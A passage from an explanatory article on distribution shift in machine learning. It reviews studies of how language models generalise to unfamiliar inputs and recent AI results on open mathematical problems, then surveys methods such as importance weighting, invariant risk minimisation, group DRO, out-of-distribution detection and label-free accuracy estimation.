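|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano made about 55 per cent more mistakes, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5 per cent of words had typos, and only another 6.1 when the share rose to 75 per cent. Typos alone should not cause a larger drop at 5 per cent than between 5 and 75 per cent, so something else about the altered questions, such as their layout, may explain part of the first drop.

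### Models whose training data are fully known

Researchers can only guess which questions are unfamiliar to a commercial model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao, Zhen Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial data. A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. In this study, each step transformed a short string of letters with one of two operations. One was the 13-place cipher that McCoy and colleagues had used, and the other moved the letters round within the string. Each training example applied two operations in a row and showed the intermediate result.

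They then changed one aspect of the data at a time.

- **Task.** The models were right every time on combinations of operations from the training data. On a new combination of the same operations, they got the whole chain right in 0.01 per cent of cases, and with an unfamiliar operation they never did.
- **Length.** Models trained on strings of four letters failed on shorter and longer ones, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. They also failed when the number of steps changed.
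- **Format.** Extra or altered symbols in the prompt reduced accuracy, and inserted symbols did the most harm.

Some of the models' working looked reasonable but led to a wrong answer. Training on a few examples of a new combination, about 0.015 per cent of the training data, was enough to fix the failure on it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a form of pattern matching that works only near the training distribution.

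Critics objected that the main model was tiny, with four layers, an internal width of 32 and fewer than a million parameters. Zhao, Tan and colleagues report that the pattern also held for other model sizes. The narrowness of the data seems a more serious limitation. Training on only a few combinations of operations does little to make a model learn them as separate parts it can rearrange, whereas web text contains a huge variety of combinations. Kempf and colleagues found that training CLIP on several styles of image improved its performance on a style missing from the training data. The experiment by Zhao, Tan and colleagues does prove that a model can produce fluent working without having learned a general method, but it doesn't show how far a model trained on a million kinds of problem would generalise.

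*Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from equally well-controlled data. Models about the size of GPT-2 were trained on artificial school mathematics problems that varied widely in structure. They solved 99 per cent of new problems from the same distribution, and also solved problems that needed more steps than any in the training data. Models of this size can therefore generalise to longer chains of reasoning, at least when the training problems are varied enough.

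To study how unfamiliar text affects a model internally, Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, which should contain no typos. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's internal values as a combination of a few features out of 4,096. When every word had a typo, describing one layer took nearly 30 per cent more features than for clean text. They think the model detects concepts that aren't in the text, and that these may distract it. Typos in MMLU questions also activated extra features in Llama 3.1 as its accuracy fell, though this doesn't establish that the extra features caused the mistakes.

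### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training a model receives after pretraining also affects how well it performs when a task changes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones.

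One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in testing they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a queen, a ten and two aces, adding the cards gives 22 under the first rule and 24 under the second. The other task was finding a route through city streets, with directions such as "north" in training and "left" in testing. The prompt stated the current rule each time. These are the results under the changed rules, for a Llama model with 11 billion parameters:

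| Task | Before further training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, pictures of cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, street photographs | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT lowered the model's performance on every changed task, and RL raised it. The gains from RL in the card game were small, though, and the best score there was only 15 per cent. RL also needed some initial SFT, because without it the model did not follow the required answer format.

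The comparison may be unfair to SFT, because the sentence stating the rule never changed during training. A model could ignore it without making more errors, just as a network could ignore the corner pixel that was always red. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested this explanation on the same card game and a puzzle about pushing boxes. When the training prompts varied, models trained with SFT performed well on new instructions. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems, and SFT with both changes matched or beat RL. The variety of the training data therefore accounts for much of the difference that Chu and colleagues attributed to the training method.

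*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a plausible explanation for why RL did well even with an unchanging prompt. A model that learns from its own answers, as in RL, tends to stay close to its existing behaviour, while SFT on answers from another source can move it much further away. The original model could already follow a rule stated in the prompt, and RL may have preserved more of that ability than SFT did.

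### Open problems in mathematics

Models have now also solved problems whose answers could not have been in any training set. When Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) appeared in August 2026, AI's greatest mathematical successes were still answers to Erdős problems, but the results soon became much broader. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

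djbinder found no support for one possible explanation, that AI is mainly good at counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that counterexamples made up 21 per cent of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

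Those 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, so the model made no publishable progress on roughly nine out of ten. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. This record is extraordinary by human standards, but unlike a test score, a count of solved problems measures what a model can do at its best and leaves out its failures.

### The 3-SAT algorithm

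One result that is especially hard to explain as recall concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem. A 3-SAT problem has $n$ variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false". The task is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment takes $2^n$ attempts, which is more than a billion for 30 variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the worst cases of such problems take exponential time. More precisely, the hypothesis is that for some constant $c$ above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest inputs.

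Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The exponent $o(n)$ grows more slowly than *n*, so for any positive *c*, however small, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps. It also solves the harder problem of counting the satisfying assignments instead of only deciding whether there is one.

An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean 4, a language in which a program checks that every step follows. An internal model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

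The training text could not have contained this algorithm, and much of the relevant literature assumed that none existed. A model that just repeated the prevailing opinion would have answered that the task was probably impossible. The model found the right answer even though it was a very unlikely one in McCoy and colleagues' terms.

### How familiar steps can lead to new results

A new theorem can be proved using existing techniques. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found his favourite technique, which replaces a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions deeply creative. The technique had already been published, but its use on those problems was new. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper similarly cites 92 works, on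 subjects as distant as tensor networks and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A list of references can't establish which ideas the proof depends on, but it suggests that the proof draws on a good deal of existing mathematics.

This fits the theory of distribution shift quite well. A proof can have near-zero probability under the training distribution *P* even though each of its steps resembles many steps in the training data. The small models in Zhao, Tan and colleagues' experiments could not recombine familiar steps in new ways, but larger models trained on far more varied data evidently can, at least sometimes.

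Recombination alone would rarely be enough, because errors accumulate. If a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it will complete the proof correctly about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, it will need only about 222 attempts at steps on average. Real research is harder, because a valid step may lead nowhere. Checking also helps with complete answers. If a method succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is over 99 per cent, and a checker can identify the successful attempt.

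Mathematics is well suited to this because programs such as Lean can check proofs. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's 372 October results came with complete Lean certificates. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which suggests how useful a reliable checker is. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, so Claude's 14 million for 3-SAT was not unusual. A blind search of that size could not find a long proof, so the model must already give useful steps a reasonable probability.

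Checkable answers also make it possible to train by reinforcement learning (RL) on many problems. Researchers disagree about what this adds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when allowed many attempts. On this evidence, RL mostly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to find solutions it could already reach. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for much longer on more varied tasks, and its model solved some problems that the original one failed at every attempt. Differences in the length and variety of training probably explain much of the disagreement. Even if RL only makes existing solutions more likely, it could still lead to discoveries, because a solution that a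 model would otherwise reach once in a million attempts is out of reach in practice.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models that solve the hardest problems may still fail easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

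The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they answered every question correctly at least once, so they had the necessary abilities. But on average they solved only 85.8 per cent of question families when that required a correct answer on every try at every variant. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

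If a model had an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right, it would get all sixteen answers (four tries at each of four questions) right only 61 per cent of the time. The actual figure is about 86 per cent, so the mistakes must cluster. The models get roughly one answer in five wrong in about 19 of the 136 families, and every answer right in the rest.

The exam is only indirect evidence about distribution shift. Some of the inconsistency comes from randomness in how models generate text, since asking the same question twice doesn't change the input. Isolating the effect of small changes to a question requires comparing a model's consistency on repeats of a single question with its consistency across the whole family.

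Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. This may be because the model's first reading of the image loses necessary detail that further reasoning can't restore. The text questions include eight families about manipulating symbols strictly by rule, similar to the tasks McCoy and colleagues tested in 2023. Such tasks now account for only a small share of the errors.

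The scores also depend on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. They required only that a majority of people could do each task, so many people would probably also make at least one mistake in sixteen answers.

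## Methods for coping with distribution shift

When a network has to label photographs from a new source, its developers may have unlabelled photographs from that source, a few labelled ones, or none at all. Different methods suit each case. No guarantee is possible without an assumption about how *P* and *Q* are related, so each method helps only where its assumption holds.

### Weighting the training examples

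With unlabelled data from *Q*, developers can make the training set resemble *Q* by counting some examples more than others. This is importance weighting. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of an example under *P* and *Q*, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\sum q\,\ell=\sum p\,\frac{q}{p}\,\ell=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{q}{p}\,\ell\right]$$

Multiplying each training loss by *q*/*p* therefore gives an unbiased estimate of a fixed network's risk under *Q*. This works only if every kind of example in *Q* also occurs in *P*, because reweighting cannot make up for examples missing from *P*.

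Under covariate shift, the labelling rule cancels from the weight, leaving *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). To estimate this ratio, developers can train a classifier to tell training photographs from test photographs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a photograph a probability *s* of coming from the test set, its weight is *s*/(1 − *s*).

Under label shift the weight is *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*). In the influenza example, 80 per cent of patients with influenza and 10 per cent of other patients have both symptoms. If 31 per cent of new patients have both, the share π of new patients with influenza satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.31, which gives π = 0.3. If 5 per cent of patients in the training data had influenza, each influenza case gets a weight of 6 and every other case a weight of about 0.74.

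Large weights are costly. When night photographs make up 1 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the test data, each one gets a weight of 50, and each daytime photograph gets about 0.505. Among 10,000 training photographs, the 100 taken at night then carry half the total weight. If the losses vary by similar amounts, the weighted average is only as precise as an ordinary average over

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{100\times50^2+9{,}900\times0.505^2}\approx 400$$

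photographs from *Q*.

### Why weights have little effect on large networks

Importance weights matter most when a model cannot fit all its training data, because they determine which errors training reduces most. A network that fits every example has no training errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that counted one class up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. By the end, networks trained with different importance weights agreed on new images about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed.

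The shape of the loss explains why importance weights have less effect as training continues. For a confident correct prediction with score *s*, cross-entropy is close to $e^{-s}$. A weight of 50 turns this into $50e^{-s}=e^{-(s-3.9)}$, which has the same effect as lowering the score by 3.9. That matters when scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they reach 100, and training keeps raising them. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the effect diminishes once a model separates the training data. For linear models, training approaches the max-margin classifier whatever the weights are, because giving an example a weight of 50 is like including 50 copies of it, which doesn't move the max-margin boundary.

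Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the problem is the loss, not the size of the network. They used a loss that falls like 1/*s* for high scores. A weight of 50 then has the same effect as dividing the score by 50, so the weight still matters however high the scores become. In tests on images of animals and faces, networks trained with the weighted new loss were up to 9 per cent more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. Under their theory, the best weights are also much larger than those from the usual formula. If one class is ten times rarer than it should be, the best weight is around 1,000 instead of 10.

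Byrd and Lipton found that a simpler remedy, penalising large weights in the network, restored some of the effect of importance weighting. When they removed some of the training examples of one class, the networks predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss did not correct this. They therefore suggest that discarding examples could replace weighting when the training set is large enough. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most extreme importance weights took over 100 epochs to lose their effect, while developers usually stop after three or four. Importance weighting can therefore still help a large network, but how much it helps depends on when training stops.

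### Matching features and adapting during use

Domain adaptation often takes a different approach, training the network to produce similar features for both distributions. If φ turns an input into features and *w* classifies them, the objective is

$$\min_{\varphi,w}\; R_P(w\circ\varphi)+\lambda\,\text{distance}\big(\varphi(P),\varphi(Q)\big)$$

where λ sets the importance of the match. One method, DANN, measures the distance with a second network that tries to tell which distribution the features came from, while the first network learns to make this impossible. Another, CORAL, matches the means and covariances of the features.

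An earlier example showed that the features can match even when test cats have the features of training dogs. Matching also fails when the proportions of the labels change. Suppose cats make up half of the training animals but 90 per cent of the test animals. If the features match exactly and the network makes no training errors, it will label half of the test animals as cats, so at least 40 per cent of its answers will be wrong. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) makes the general point that the distribution of a useful feature can change, in which case forcing it to stay the same is a mistake.

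Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network while it is in use. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored average from each internal value and divide by a stored standard deviation. One method, BN-Adapt, recalculates the average and standard deviation from the current test images. Suppose a feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, so a value of 12 becomes +1. If poor light halves all the values, the same object gives 6, which becomes −2 with the stored average and standard deviation. With the recalculated average of 5 and standard deviation of 1, it becomes +1 again.

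This assumes that the shift changes the general level and spread of the features but not what the images show. If a batch contains only cats, for example, subtracting its average removes what the cats have in common. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, note that such adaptive methods have no performance guarantee.

### Invariant risk minimisation

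Developers who have no data from *Q* may still have training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. Ordinary training pools this data. Arjovsky and colleagues instead look for features whose relationship with the label is the same in each environment.

Suppose there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and the usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) appears in 80 per cent of photographs from one country and 90 per cent from another. Given only a grass background, the best estimate of the probability of a cow is 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No classifier that uses only the background can be the best possible in both, but one that uses the animal's shape can. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) makes this a requirement:

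$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

Here $R_e$ is the risk in environment *e*, Φ produces the features and *w* classifies them. Solving this exactly is impractical, because each change to Φ would require finding the best classifier for each environment again. The practical version uses a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

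Φ now produces the scores themselves, and *w* is a single number that multiplies them. The penalty is positive if making the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment. A rule based on the background would need larger scores in the second country and smaller ones in the first, so its penalty is positive.

IRM requires the shortcut to vary between the training environments. If the usual background appeared in 90 per cent of photographs from both countries, the background would satisfy the constraint as well as the animal does. The relationship between the stable features and the label must also hold in *Q*. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the main guarantee for IRM covers only linear models with sufficiently diverse training environments.

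### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the risk in whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R_{P_g}(f)$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group *g*. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so this also limits the risk under every *Q* that mixes the same groups in different proportions. It does not protect against new kinds of input. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst environment's risk is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the risks, so the resulting model can still rely on a shortcut that helps in all the training environments.

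Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. These are the test accuracies on the worst group:

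| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, the network fits almost every example, so the loss is close to zero even in the worst training group and group DRO has little to improve. Strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting the examples this closely, and the objective then determines which groups it gets wrong. Average accuracy with group DRO was only about one to three percentage points lower than with ordinary training under the same regularisation.

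Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though this may be less of an obstacle than it was. On five tabular datasets, a method in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) estimated the groups and averaged 72.6 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 71.8 for group DRO with the true groups. The groups themselves can also change, which is a harder problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, and most existing methods became notably less accurate on the worst group.

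### How the methods compare with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed to compare such methods under the same conditions. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each time leaving out one environment for testing. Every method had 20 random choices of settings. These are the average accuracies for some of the nine methods, depending on which data they used to choose the settings:

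| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average, whichever way the settings were chosen. The study's version of ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, probably because it used a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning.

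Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is an exception to the averages. Its colours predict the label to a different extent in each environment, which is the situation IRM was designed for. With settings chosen on the training environments, IRM scored 51.8 per cent and ERM 52.0. With settings chosen on the test environment, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ERM 58.5. IRM could therefore avoid the colour shortcut, but developers needed labelled data from *Q* to find the right settings.

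Wiles and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after training over 85,000 models with 19 methods. They separated three kinds of shift:

| Shift | Example | What helped most consistently |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation disappears | Cows are no longer mostly on grass | Learned augmentation |
| A rare kind of input becomes common | Many more night photographs | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| A new kind of input appears | Photographs from a new hospital | Pretraining and standard augmentation |

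Learned augmentation uses a network to alter one property of an image, for example by changing a grass background to sand. No method was best on every dataset, and Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to choose one in advance.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Wiles and colleagues counted pretraining and augmentation as improvements over a plain network, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included both in their ERM baseline for most datasets. Both results suggest trying pretraining and augmentation first.

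Later comparisons have not produced a clear winner. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That is true for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6 per cent and ERM 65.6, but not for diagnosing faults in motors, where the best method scored 78.2 per cent and ERM 69.9. A network trained on the target data scored 99.9 per cent on the motors, so the best method closed only about 28 per cent of the gap between ERM and that network. One method that did very well at recognising actions in kitchens came last on the motors.

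Methods for coping with distribution shift may add less to large pretrained models. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) improved on pooled ERM by giving the model a description of each image's style, but the gain was marginal for the largest models. Standard benchmarks may also be too easy for these models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that CLIP does well on them partly because its pretraining data may have included similar images.

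Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, propose that empirical risk minimisation does well when the training environments differ greatly. Their experiments used only synthetic data. The more varied environments also had a weaker shortcut on average, and a network would rely less on a weaker shortcut even in a single environment, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of variety.

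### Using a few labelled examples

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. The number of labelled examples needed depends on how much of the network has to change. The pneumonia network from Guangzhou might need only a new cut-off. With 100 healthy local patients, the developers could measure a false-alarm rate of around 10 per cent to within about 6 percentage points. They would also need some patients with pneumonia to check how many cases the new cut-off missed.

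A larger change is to retrain only the last layer. This often reduces reliance on shortcuts because the network has already learned to recognise the animal, but its last layer relies too much on the background. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated reports that this helps even when the new examples have the same imbalance as the training set, and found no improvement over ERM in that case. The benefit came mainly from a better balance of groups in the new examples, so a modest set with plenty of cows on sand should be more useful than a larger one with the usual backgrounds.

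A small number of examples can be enough if they cover the right cases. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land helped group DRO reach 86 per cent accuracy on the worst group. The small models in the chain-of-thought experiments also learned a new combination of steps from a few examples.

Fine-tuning on *Q* can reduce accuracy on *P*, as well as on other distributions. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analysed this for a one-layer transformer that has to find the relevant item in its input. The share of attention on the correct item is

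$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+\sum e^{\beta}}$$

where α is the score of the correct item and each β is the score of a wrong one. They proved that fine-tuning on shifted data keeps raising α for the original inputs, but can either raise or lower the β scores. Suppose α is 5 and nine wrong items each score 0, so the correct item gets 94 per cent of the attention. If fine-tuning raises α to 5.5 and the other scores to 2, its share falls to 79 per cent. If the other scores fall to −1 instead, its share rises to 99 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore does not always cause forgetting, but developers need to test the new network on *P* as well as *Q*.

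### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If developers cannot make a network accurate on unfamiliar inputs, they can try to detect such inputs and pass them to a person. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags inputs that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the highest probability the network assigns to any class. Other scores use the distance between the input's features and those of the training examples.

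These methods assume that a network is less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. This assumption often fails because networks can be very confident on inputs far from their training data. Most tests of these methods also use objects from entirely new classes, so they don't measure how well the methods detect familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. The methods might miss a cow on sand, for example, because both cows and sand are familiar.

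In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on 56 versions of the same ImageNet network, each trained differently. No detector was best on every version. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard network (76 per cent), then declined slightly. The decline occurred because some training methods that raise accuracy also make the network's outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images more alike. Developers therefore have to test a detector with the particular network they plan to use.

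Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It will flag 80 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers may also want to estimate a network's accuracy on *Q* before anyone has labelled the new data. They can do this using agreement on the line, which Baek and colleagues reported in 2022. For many shifts, the rate at which two networks agree on *Q* is a linear function of the rate at which they agree on *P*, on the same rescaled axes as accuracy on the line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) explains that this line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. Developers can therefore fit the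 agreement line to several networks without labels from *Q*, then use it to convert a network's accuracy on *P* into an estimate for *Q*.

This method assumes that accuracy follows a line and that the networks make sufficiently different mistakes. Liang and colleagues found that it systematically overestimates accuracy when the training data contain shortcuts. For example, if every network labels a cow on sand as a camel, they agree but are all wrong.

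Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, rank networks without using any data from *Q*. They compare a network's outputs for related pairs of images, such as two X-rays of the same patient, with its outputs for random pairs:

$$\text{STAMP}=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference for related pairs}}{\text{average squared difference for random pairs}}$$

A high STAMP score means that a model's outputs depend more on the patient or object than on incidental differences between images. Across 44 chest X-ray models, the rank correlation between STAMP and performance on three outside datasets was 0.84 to 0.86. For 27 ImageNet models tested on ObjectNet, it was 0.98. On a fourth X-ray dataset, which covered only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31, but calculating the score from the pneumonia output alone raised it to 0.66.

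The theory behind STAMP assumes that the labelling rule stays the same, the shift is limited, and the network's outputs change smoothly with its inputs. It also assumes that networks whose outputs vary more within a class make more errors on *Q*. A shortcut could break this last assumption. If a network relies on a feature that is the same across a patient's X-rays but unrelated to the disease, its outputs will be consistent and its score will be high.

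STAMP gives a ranking, not an estimate of accuracy. On the three main X-ray datasets, it tracked outside performance no better than the models' ordinary test results on *P*, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.76 compared with 0.79 to 0.83. Its main advantage for X-rays is that it needs no disease labels. Where developers can obtain labels from *Q*, 200 cases are enough to estimate accuracy to within about 10 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality, provided the cases are independent draws from *Q*.
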